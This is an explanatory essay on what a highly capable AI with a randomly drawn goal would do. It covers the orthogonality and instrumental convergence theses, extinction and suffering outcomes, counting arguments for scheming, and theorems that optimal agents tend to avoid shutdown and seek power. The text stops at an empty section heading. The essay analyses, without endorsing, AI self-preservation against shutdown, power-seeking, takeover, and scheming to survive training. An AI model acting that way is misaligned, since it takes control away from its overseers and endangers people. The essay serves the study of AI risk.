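# What happens if an AI system's goals are drawn at random, and how its capability changes the outcome

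## The question and the terms it needs

Many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on a thought experiment. Engineers build a system far more capable than any person, and its goal, meaning what it will act to bring about, is drawn at random from all possible goals. The question is what then happens to people. Nobody proposes to build an AI system this way. The random draw is a baseline for roughly what to expect if developers can make a system capable but can't control what it pursues.

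An informal version of the argument compares the baseline with a more realistic system, using numbers invented for illustration. Suppose that a superintelligence (a system that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field) with a random goal brings human extinction with probability 99% and human prosperity with probability 1%. A second superintelligence, which its developers trained on human writing and human feedback, supports human survival with probability 90%, causes extinction with probability 9% and causes suffering with probability 1%. The choice between them depends on how bad the suffering outcome is, which the probability of extinction alone doesn't show. If a future in which people do well scores +1, extinction 0 and the suffering outcome −*s*, the random system is worth 0.01 and the trained one 0.90 − 0.01*s*. Anyone who thinks the suffering outcome is more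 than 89 times as bad as the good future is good should therefore prefer the random system.

### What a goal is

A goal, in this literature, is a ranking of outcomes: it settles which ways the world could turn out the system will act to bring about ahead of which others. A bare ranking is not enough once actions have uncertain results, because the system must then weigh a small chance of something excellent against a large chance of something mediocre. Economists handle this with a utility function, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described in a 2008 conference talk as a real-valued weighting of how desirable different outcomes are (Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, published the transcript). A system with utility function *U* chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

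$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

where *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability the system assigns to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*.

Omohundro uses circular preferences to explain why a machine might come to have a utility function. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up anywhere they like better. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such loops, and by the expected utility theorem, once it has removed them all it will behave in a way that maximises some utility function. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more cautious. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he points out that an agent loses little by keeping some inconsistencies if it never meets anyone ready to exploit them. The basic worry doesn't depend on the theorem. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an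 Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) requires only that a system make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.

The thought experiment needs a system whose goal ranks states of the real world and whose model covers that world well enough to plan in it. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space of chess. Extra computing power would therefore never lead the program to do anything except play chess, and talk of it fighting off its owners is confused. This seems right about ordinary chess programs, and it fits with Carlsmith's treatment of AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, which plans but has a model of the world that covers only the board.

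Small differences in what the goal ranks can also matter. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function refers to the number in the register, the robot does best by increasing the number directly instead of playing. If the function refers to games won, changing the register achieves nothing.

### Why any goal is possible, and what most goals have in common

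Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes a random goal conceivable. In his 2012 paper, he claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", where a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. On that narrow definition, a very intelligent agent can have a goal that everyone else finds absurd. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning. For the same reason, the thesis holds even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being to act well, since a system might be excellent at planning but lack the ability to grasp those truths.

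Bostrom allows for minor exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The stock example, which predates the thesis, comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which converts first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. He first uses paperclips to show that an artificial mind could have a "completely arbitrary" goal. Later in the paper, he gives one way such a goal might come about, in which a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the system. In that story, the goal is arbitrary in its content but isn't drawn at random.

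The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goal could exist. It doesn't assign them probabilities, so it doesn't show that an advanced system is likely to end up with a goal like this. Bostrom says in a footnote that he is claiming only logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal, whether arbitrary or humane, might be hard. He adds, as a separate and weaker claim, that a machine which cares only about calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human-like values. Other writers go much further. *The problem* (2025), an introduction to AI as an extinction threat that first appeared on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asserts that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. This claim about proportions depends on how one counts goals and on whether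 training resembles a draw from the goals counted, both of which critics dispute.

Bostrom lists three ways one might predict what an AI system will do. The first is to assume that its designers succeeded in giving it the goal they intended. The second applies if the system began as a copy of a human brain, since it might then have inherited human motives. The third is to look for things that would be useful whatever its goal. If the goal is drawn at random, only the third remains, because the goal comes from neither the designers nor a human brain.

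In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "present unless explicitly counteracted". His example is a robot that plays chess. If it is switched off, it plays no more chess, so by its own utility function almost anything that keeps it running is better than being unplugged. Similar reasoning gives the robot a motive to protect its utility function, because a future version that cared about checkers would play less chess. It also has a motive to gather space, time, matter and energy, which help with almost any goal.

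Bostrom restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. Under this thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He names self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests the kind of urge people feel. People file tax returns for many different ends, for example, without having a drive to do it.

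The ranges of goals and situations in Bostrom's wording both have exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a system that aims to use as few resources as possible, which has no reason to collect them. Bostrom concedes that an agent that can't easily acquire or use resources may not find it worth the trouble, and that powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways he does not claim to understand. His formulation is also informal, with no measure over goals and no proof. The theorems that later authors proved about power-seeking depend heavily on how they fill those gaps.

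The worry comes from combining the two theses. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi might harm people without any ill will, because they are made of matter and occupy a planet that it could use, and they might switch it off. Its goal is *indifferent*, meaning that nothing that happens to people or other sentient beings counts in it for or against an outcome.

### Five things that could happen

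Survival and extinction are too coarse a pair of categories for this question. At least five outcomes need separate names.

1. No serious harm: people go on running their own affairs, whether because the system is too weak to matter or because its goal asks for very little.
2. Extinction: every human dies.
3. Disempowerment with survivors: people live on but no longer have a say in what happens to the world.
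4. A suffering outcome, or s-risk: severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far.
5. A good future: people flourish, with the system's help or at least with its toleration.

The definition of a suffering outcome comes from Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. They observe that most earlier work treated extinction as the worst case, and they argue that civilisations, like individual people, can meet fates worse than death. Extinction and a suffering outcome can each happen without the other. If the pi machine dismantled the Earth for computing hardware, killing everyone quickly and creating no new minds, the extinction would be an enormous loss, but nobody would be left to suffer. If humanity instead survived and spread, but most people endured terrible pain for most of their lives,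 many would judge that future worse than extinction. The definition doesn't require the victims to be human, so a future without any people could still be a suffering outcome if enough other minds were in torment.

Disempowerment is harder to define because authors use the term differently. For Carlsmith, it means that more or less all humans permanently lose power to AI systems they no longer control, and killing those humans is one way this could happen. He compares their situation to that of chimpanzees, which have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or institution rules it. Sotala and Gloor describe "value extinction", in which some form of humanity may survive, but an AI system controls the future and has values that everyone alive today would find worthless.

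Even in the narrower sense, where people survive, disempowerment may be only a stage. A system that seizes control might still need people to run its power stations. It could keep them alive until robots can do the work, then divert the water and farmland they depend on, causing human extinction. Or it could keep its workers indefinitely, in vast numbers and in misery, which would be both disempowerment and a suffering outcome. A takeover, in which AI systems gain effectively all power against the intentions of the people who built them, can lead to any of these outcomes, and in principle to a good future as well.

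Bostrom's 2003 paper describes a good future in which a superintelligence ends disease and poverty and offers people indefinite lifespans. He thinks the benefits could be so large that even a tiny share would guarantee someone a very long and very good life. He also warns of a false utopia, a future that looks desirable now but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. Even if a system treated people well, that would not prove it had a good goal. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi might serve human welfare for years because that happened to be the best way to get them computed. On Bostrom's account, it would turn against people as soon as it expected more digits from doing so.

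### What "capable" means

The same goal can be harmless in one system and fatal in another, and describing the difference as "more intelligent" is too vague. For this question, capability has three parts, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another.

Knowledge and planning come nearest to what people usually mean by intelligence. Carlsmith requires that a system plan in pursuit of objectives and have what he calls strategic awareness. This means its model of the world is good enough to answer, about as well as a human could, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. Without strategic awareness, the arguments for instrumental convergence don't apply to a system's behaviour, because it may have reason to avoid shutdown but be unable to recognise it.

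A highly capable AI system may still have little power relative to others. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Whether a system's bid for power succeeds depends on its abilities and on its opponents, who by then may have their own AI systems, including some built to detect and contain such bids. A program that could break into any computer network of 2021 might fail against later defences. Other AI systems with goals of their own might also block the bid or join it. Outperforming the best individual experts also takes far less ability than outperforming whole institutions equipped with the best available technology.

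The remaining part is independence from human labour. Computers need electricity, spare parts and replacement chips, and semiconductor factories cost billions of dollars. Carlsmith notes that a power-seeking system would find automated factories, laboratories and vehicles much easier to control than ones that need human workers, whom it would have to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten. Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, discussed the practical side of extinction in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer concluded that to cause extinction, an AI system would have to want to do so, control the means of destruction, get people to help while staying hidden, and keep operating after society collapsed.

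The condition that the system must want extinction is open to challenge, since the paperclip machine kills people as a side effect. The condition that it must be able to operate after a collapse is much harder to dismiss, and it applies whatever the goal is. A system that cannot keep its hardware running without people has a reason to keep at least some of them alive, and that reason weakens as machines take over that work.

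## What it means to draw a goal at random

In the thought experiment, a system's goal is drawn at random, and its capability determines how much of that goal it can carry out. A random draw is defined only once someone specifies a *goal distribution*, which is a list of possible goals with a probability for each. Any claim that "most goals" are dangerous, or harmless, relies on a goal distribution, even if it is never stated. Writers on the subject use at least four different distributions, which lead to very different conclusions.

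### Independent rewards on world states

The easiest distribution to work with mathematically starts from a finite list of states, each a snapshot of the whole world at one moment. Each state gets a reward, a number for how desirable the state is under the goal. Each reward is drawn separately at random, say uniformly between 0 and 1. The best-known theorems on whether random goals lead to power-seeking assume draws of this kind.

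Suppose a system is capable enough to put the world permanently into any of 1,000 end states. People are doing well in one, people live in torment in another, and the remaining 998 contain no people. The system brings about whichever state has the highest reward. The rewards are drawn without favoring any state, so each state is equally likely to have the highest. This gives a 0.1% chance of the good state, a 0.1% chance of torment and a 99.8% chance of human extinction.

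A goal drawn at random would rank the good state above any one empty state half the time, so these goals aren't hostile to people. The good state almost never ranks first because it has to rank above 998 empty states at once.

The least realistic assumption is that each world's reward is drawn independently. A world where people flourish and the same world with one pebble moved get unrelated rewards, so a goal could rank the first at the top and the second near the bottom. Nobody has preferences like that, and it would be strange if an AI system did.

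### The same draw over three descriptions

A uniform draw doesn't have to be over states. It could instead be over the example's three descriptions (people are well, people are in torment, there are no people), which would give each a probability of one third. The world and the system would be the same, but the chance of extinction would fall from 99.8% to 33.3%, and the chance of torment would rise more than three-hundredfold.

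The scoring used earlier gives the good future +1, extinction 0 and torment −*s*. The draw over states then has an expected value of 0.001(1 − *s*), and the draw over descriptions has an expected value of (1 − *s*)/3. If torment is ten times as bad as the good future is good, the values are −0.009 and −3. The random system is therefore worse than certain extinction under both draws, though only barely under the draw over states.

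Someone who is unsure which count to use has to weight each one by their confidence in it. If they have 95% confidence in the 1,000 states and 5% in the three descriptions, their chance of torment is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 33.3%, or about 1.8%, and nearly all of it comes from the count they think is probably wrong.

The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests a way to choose between partitions (ways of dividing up the possibilities). If one variable explains another, he says, we should assign equal probabilities to the possible values of the explanatory variable. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) discusses this suggestion without accepting it. On Huemer's view, the choice of partition depends on what explains which end state the system brings about. If the system stored a separate number for each of the 1,000 states, those numbers would explain it, and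 counting states would make sense. If the system stored a general concept and used it to work out which states qualify, counting concepts would make more sense.

One objection to the first option is that no real system could store a number for every possible state of the world. But the three descriptions are no better justified, because a person picked them as the distinctions that matter to people. A system with thousands of concepts, such as paperclips, digits of pi and symmetry, would have very few that involve human welfare, so a count over its concepts might be closer to 998 to 2 than to thirds. The thirds also depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. Splitting "no people" into "no people, Earth intact" and "no people, Earth dismantled" turns the thirds into quarters and raises the chance of extinction to 50%.

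Counting states has the same trouble. Someone could divide the good state into a million versions according to who lives where, leave the other 999 states, which are empty, undivided, and conclude that a random goal leads to a good future 99.9% of the time. This is cheating, because a fair count would divide the empty states just as finely. But deciding what "just as finely" means requires a reason from outside the count, and the best reason would be knowledge of the process that produces the goal.

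### Utilities over whole histories

A goal can rank whole histories instead of snapshots, where a history is everything the system observes and does, in order. This is natural to allow because people care about histories too. For example, they care whether a promise was kept, even when keeping it and breaking it would leave the world in much the same final state.

Allowing it removes nearly all the content from the claim that a system maximises some utility function. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah starts with an arbitrary policy, a rule that fixes what the system does after any history, and defines

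$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The policy earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less, so the original policy maximises this utility function. The construction also works for a robot that only twitches, and for an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". It works too for Omohundro's traveller with circular preferences, who wastes no fuel if she values a history of having driven in circles.

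Knowing that a system's goal was drawn at random over histories therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do. Suppose that a system has two buttons and presses one of them ten times. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and if each gets an independent random utility, each is equally likely to be the best. Half of them begin with the left button, and after any series of presses, half of the sequences still possible continue with the left button. An observer who doesn't know the goal therefore can't distinguish a perfect maximiser from a system that chooses each button by flipping a coin.

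Shah uses this against the argument that a superintelligence will avoid exploitable inconsistencies, so it will maximise expected utility, and so it will be dangerous. The second claim is true of everything, so it can't support the third. Also, not every error in a utility function over histories is dangerous. If the function wrongly assigns a 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe for no reason, it is slightly wrong and the harm is minor. People worry about errors in high-level concepts, such as whether it matters that human experiences reflect reality, and utility functions with such errors are a small, special group.

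Even if the objection holds, there are other reasons to expect goals about outcomes. Shah expects that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function has to be fairly simple for a system to represent it. Developers also tend to reward systems for results, and a system that ran in circles would score badly. Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah and argues, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that the coherence arguments do push systems toward being goal-directed.

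How strongly a system pursues its goal is a separate question. In a later piece, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace points out that no physical system can maximise utility exactly, because doing so is computationally intractable. She imagines a house-tidying robot made of a huge number of reflexes ("if body is in hallway, move North"). It would reliably produce tidy houses, but it would not tend to look for strange new ways to tidy or to make itself more consistent. There may be no good answer to the question of which goal such a system drew.

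### Weights that favour simple goals

Independent draws make a complicated goal as likely as a simple one. A common alternative gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. If a goal's shortest description takes *L* bits, its weight is proportional to 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so a 100-bit goal is 1,024 times as likely as a 110-bit one. This deals with the pebble problem, because a short rule such as "as many paperclips as possible" gives similar scores to similar worlds. It also makes the twitching robot's goal more likely than one that requires a patternless sequence of button presses.

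The weights depend on the language used to describe the goals. "People are well" is three words of English, but those words rely on everything an English speaker already knows about people. In a language that mentions only particles and positions, defining a person would take an enormous number of bits, while defining a completely black universe would take few. A system that has learned from human writing presumably already has the concept of a person, so its descriptions of goals about people could be short, whether those goals are welcome or terrible.

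Belrose and Pope object that calling a goal "simple" may add nothing to calling it likely. An efficient language gives short codes to likely hypotheses, so a goal that is simple in that language is just a likely one. This objection seems fair. Weighting goals by simplicity is informative only if someone chooses the language on other grounds, for instance by studying which functions neural networks learn easily.

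### The distribution that training produces

AI developers don't use any of these draws. They start a neural network with random weights and apply stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve performance on training data. Chance still plays some part, through the starting weights and the order of the data. If a developer ran the same training many times, the resulting goals would form a goal distribution, and this is the one that matters for any real system. Nobody can write it down, although experiments can measure what particular trained models pursue.

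Grace thinks the goal an AI system gets from training may not resemble a random draw. As she outlines the standard case for extinction risk, one step is that training fails to instil the intended goal and leaves a "randomly aberrant" one. She answers that a system trained on human-like goals will have something near them, and asks how near it has to be. Human values vary between people, so a future run by an AI system whose goal fell within that range might be no worse than one run by some other human.

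Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that value is fragile: if a description of what people want leaves out boredom, the best future by that description might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But image generators almost never leave out the nose. Someone working from memory might make that kind of mistake, such as a child drawing a face or a philosopher writing down human values.

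The comparison is limited because people judge a face generator on faces much like the ones it learned from, whereas a superintelligence would choose among outcomes unlike anything in its training, and would search them for extremes. Grace herself says the distance could become large, because training might produce a system that pretends to have the intended goal while it waits for a chance to pursue its own. She writes that its own goal "could be just about anything".

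The essay *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that intelligence and goals are normally linked unless someone makes an effort to separate them. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, hold that systems trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from human ones. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of their book, objects that they support this claim with an analogy to evolution rather than a theory that data could refute.

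For a real system, then, the random draw is at most a model of one kind of failure. If *q* is the probability that training leaves a goal with no relation to the intended one, the chance of an outcome is

$$P(\text{outcome})=(1-q)\,P_{\text{related}}(\text{outcome})+q\,P_{\text{random}}(\text{outcome}).$$

If *q* is 10%, the random part adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of torment when the 1,000 states are treated as equally likely, and 3.3 points when the three descriptions are.

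### Reversing a goal

Some conclusions hold for every distribution in which each goal is exactly as likely as its opposite, which reverses all of its comparisons (*P*(*U*) = *P*(−*U*)). For any two outcomes A and B, goals that rank A above B are then exactly as common as goals that rank B above A, so goals that favour human welfare are no more common than goals that oppose it. Independent uniform rewards have this symmetry because any ranking of the states is as likely to be drawn as its reverse.

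What a reversal does to people depends on what the goal was about. In the 1,000-state example:

| What the goal ranks | Best end state | Best end state after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people exist | Either of the two with people | Any of the 998 without people |
| How well people are | The good state | Torment |
| How many paperclips exist | The one with most paperclips | The one with fewest |

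Reversing the goal that humans exist leads to extinction, and reversing the goal that they be well leads to suffering. The first goal is dangerous even when it isn't reversed, because it is satisfied equally well if humans exist in torment.

The paperclip row is the usual case when a goal is drawn over states. Reversing an indifferent goal gives another indifferent goal. A paperclip minimiser would have a practical reason to deal with people, because they make paperclips, but it would gain nothing from their pain. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* draws a related contrast between a paperclip maximiser, which has no interest in torturing anyone, and a more human-like system, which might.

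Neither of the more realistic distributions keeps the symmetry exactly. If reversing a goal adds a one-bit minus sign to its description, the reversed goal is half as likely as the original, which is a small difference next to the gap between 0.1% and a third. Training should break the symmetry much more strongly, because developers reward helpful behaviour and penalise cruelty. But training also teaches a system the concept of human welfare, which is needed both for a goal of helping people and for a goal of making them suffer. Training could therefore make both goals more likely than they would be in a draw over states, even while it greatly favours the good one.

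### The counting argument

The best-known attempt to get from "most goals" to a prediction about trained systems concerns *scheming*, which means performing well in training as part of a strategy for getting power later. Carlsmith sets out the argument in four steps in *Scheming AIs* (2023).

1. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, because good performance has to follow from the goal itself.
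2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the current training episode. Whether it cares about paperclips or digits of pi, it has the same reason to give the answers its trainers are looking for, since this helps it survive training with its goal intact.
3. So there are "more" schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, SGD will probably select a schemer.

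Step 2 assumes that scheming works, meaning that a system can protect its goal from training by behaving well. If training would alter the goal anyway, the system would have much less reason to scheme. Most of the dispute is about Step 4, which turns a count into a probability.

Carlsmith doesn't endorse the strict version, because SGD might favour one group over the other whatever their sizes. He relies more on what he calls the hazy counting argument, which holds that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some further reason to think training would avoid them. He admits that this is "not especially principled". He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, aware of its situation, and trained with standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks.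 He thinks the risk is higher for more powerful models.

### Belrose and Pope's objection

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their main argument is a parody of the counting argument for scheming. A network that generalises beyond its training data has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that merely memorises the data can do anything on new inputs. By the parody's logic, there are therefore "more" memorisers, so SGD should produce one.

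They quantify this with an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup> ways to assign a sum to every pair. The network trained on 992 problems. Around 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> assignments get all 992 right, and the share of these that also gets more than half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet networks trained on the problem do learn to add unseen numbers.

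The memorising networks do exist. When Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out data, the resulting networks had near-perfect training scores but did no better than chance on test data. Many of these networks are close to the one that ordinary training finds. In one illustration, the ordinary network reached 98% accuracy on test data, while the memorising networks near it stayed below 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

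Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. They argue that the rule works for dice because people manufacture dice so that each face is equally likely. Even for dice, it fails if one counts every orientation in which a die could come to rest, since dice almost never end up balanced on a corner. One can also use the rule to give any event a 50% chance by grouping the possibilities into two, that it happens and that it doesn't.

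Huemer's restriction might justify the count if goals explained behaviour. Belrose and Pope argue against this defence too, denying that trained networks are likely to contain a "goal slot", separate from the machinery that achieves goals, whose contents could have been anything. Keeping the two apart is inefficient because the network has to preserve information that is useless for its current task. Even an explicit inner objective may not govern behaviour in the way the word "goal" suggests. In their example, a hospital system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. More search would lead it to plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, not to blackmailing the management into cancelling surgery.

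### Replies

One reply is that the parody counts the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. A count over settings therefore predicts that networks generalise, as they do. Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay made this point, and one added that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, because a function with a short specification leaves spare bits that can take any value, so more settings produce it. Another commenter asked what counting adds once the possibilities have unequal weights. The reply was that under every reasonable weighting, most goals still differ from human ones. That may be true, but it is a claim about the weightings and needs its own defence.

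A different reply seems to me stronger than the first, and it doesn't depend on any measure.

A schemer doesn't overfit. It gives good answers on both the training data and the test data for the same reason, so the fact that networks generalise well doesn't distinguish schemers from honest systems. Carlsmith made this point in reply to Belrose and Pope, and asked what property non-schemers have and schemers lack that SGD is supposed to favour.

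Belrose and Pope suggest reasons why training might not produce a schemer. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle cue that it could now escape. Scheming also seems to need long chains of reasoning, which are hard to fit into the shallow circuits that they think make up most of a network. One of their critics grants that deception takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but adds that anyone discussing a powerful future system has already assumed that it can plan and deceive. Experiments, unlike counting possible goals, could settle these claims about how training works.

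Carlsmith defends the hazy version with an example. Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. If we find out that he also went golfing, in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, we learn something about his leisure but very little about his dinner. However, if we find out that he loves Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. Carlsmith accepts that good evidence about what SGD favours would override the count in the same way.

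*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares AI goals to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Picking the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference gives a probability of 1/3. Picking a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2. Picking the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. All three methods are uniform draws, so the question has no answer until someone chooses one.

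A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare on almost any way of setting up the draw. The reply called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". Of all the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but such animals commonly have them because evolution selects for them. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges makes a harsher comparison, with creationists who calculate that a working protein could never arise by chance. The example of legs shows that selection can make a trait common however rare it is among the possibilities, but not that training selects for goals that are safe for people. The 2026 post says that nobody really knows how hard it is to set up a process that does.

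The same commenter gave some figures, warning that they were the first numbers to come to mind. The chance that a random superintelligent neural network is friendly might be one in 10<sup>9,999</sup>. Starting from a network trained on human text might raise it to about 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. If figures like these are right, the chance of friendliness depends almost entirely on the details of training, and the estimate for a random network could be wrong by thousands of orders of magnitude without changing the final estimate.

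## Whether random goals lead to power-seeking

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that a system with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and to gather resources. Several researchers have since tried to prove this for goals drawn at random. Their theorems show that such a system tends to keep its options open. Concluding that it would also take power away from people requires further assumptions, and critics of the argument mostly dispute those assumptions.

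### One end state against many

Suppose a system can either let its operators switch it off, which leaves the world in one end state for good, or stay on and settle the world permanently into any one of *n* other end states. Each of the *n* + 1 end states gets an independent random reward from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. The system is also perfectly patient, meaning that it cares which end state the world reaches but not how long that takes.

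Every end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown comes first with probability 1/(*n* + 1). In all other cases the system does better by staying on:

$$P(\text{staying on is optimal})=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

This is 75% for *n* = 3, 90% for *n* = 9 and 99% for *n* = 99. A random goal favors shutdown only if it ranks shutdown above every alternative, just as the good state in the 1,000-state example had to rank above every other state.

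Capability affects the result through *n*, which counts only the end states that the system can bring about. A weak system that can reach three end states by staying on would accept shutdown for a quarter of all goals. If it learned to reach 99, it would accept shutdown for 1% of them, even though goals were still drawn the same way.

### The theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result about Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. An MDP has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities of reaching each state after taking a given action in a given state. A reward function assigns a reward to each state. A reward *t* steps away counts γ<sup>*t*</sup> times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so a higher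 γ means a more patient agent. Shutdown is usually modeled as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, γ) is the most discounted reward an agent can expect when it starts in state *s* with reward function *R*, the power of that state is

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big],$$

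where *D* is the distribution from which the reward function comes. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't control where it already is. The fraction in front turns a long sum of rewards into an average per step.

With independent rewards between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of a single random reward. A state from which the agent can stay put or move permanently to one other state has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. Having more options raises the average reward of the best one.

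This measure depends on *D*. If the agent only ever gets reward for being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compare all the reward functions that can be made by rearranging the same rewards among the states, a set they call an orbit. If shutdown is the best end state under one of these functions, swapping its reward with that of another end state the agent can reach makes staying on best. The same swap always turns different functions into different functions, so at least as many functions in the orbit make staying on best as make shutdown best. This holds for the orbit of every reward function, so the theorem doesn't assume that rewards are uniform or independent.

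For a perfectly patient agent, the theorem only requires that the end states reachable by one route include a copy of those reachable by the other. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a nearby ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who turns away can still reach thousands of end states. Turning away is therefore optimal for most rearrangements of a reward function, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's normal score. For agents with other discount rates, the theorem also requires the intermediate steps to match, which is rare in real environments.

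The proofs cover agents that follow an optimal policy in a finite environment whose state they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues say that many real tasks aren't fully observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to hold in those cases too, but they don't prove it.

It is not true by definition that optimal agents go where they have the most power. In one of the paper's small environments, an agent that goes north can reach three end states, while one that goes north-east can reach only two of those three. Going north gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, because the trip north is a detour for most reward functions.

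### Impatience and ignorance

An agent with a discount factor of zero (γ = 0) maximizes only the reward of the next state. If each action leads to one next state and the rewards are independent, shutting down and staying on are equally likely to be optimal, however many options come later.

For discount rates in between, the shutdown example has an exact answer when rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose that a system which stays on must first pass through *k* intermediate states, with random rewards of their own and no choices along the way, before it can pick an end state. Then

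$$P(\text{staying on is optimal})=\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{2}+\gamma^{k}\,\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With 99 end states and γ = 0.9, the probability is 94% with one intermediate state and 67% with ten. A system that reaches its options faster therefore has more reason to avoid shutdown, even if γ stays the same.

A system's power also depends on what it knows. Turner and colleagues point out that a person could, in a sense, choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win the lottery. They illustrate this with an environment that has five end states and a huge number of actions. Two of the end states can each be reached by only one action, while the other three are easy to reach. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has power 1/2. Once it has found the three easy end states, its power is 3/4, and if it could find all five, its power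 would be 5/6.

Learning also changes which action seeks power. In this environment, going left leads to two end states that are easy to find, while going right leads to one that is easy to find and two that are nearly impossible to find. An agent with limited knowledge therefore gains more power by going left, but an agent that knows everything gains more by going right. Predicting a real system's behaviour from these theorems would therefore require knowing what the system believes it can do.

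### Systems that aren't optimal

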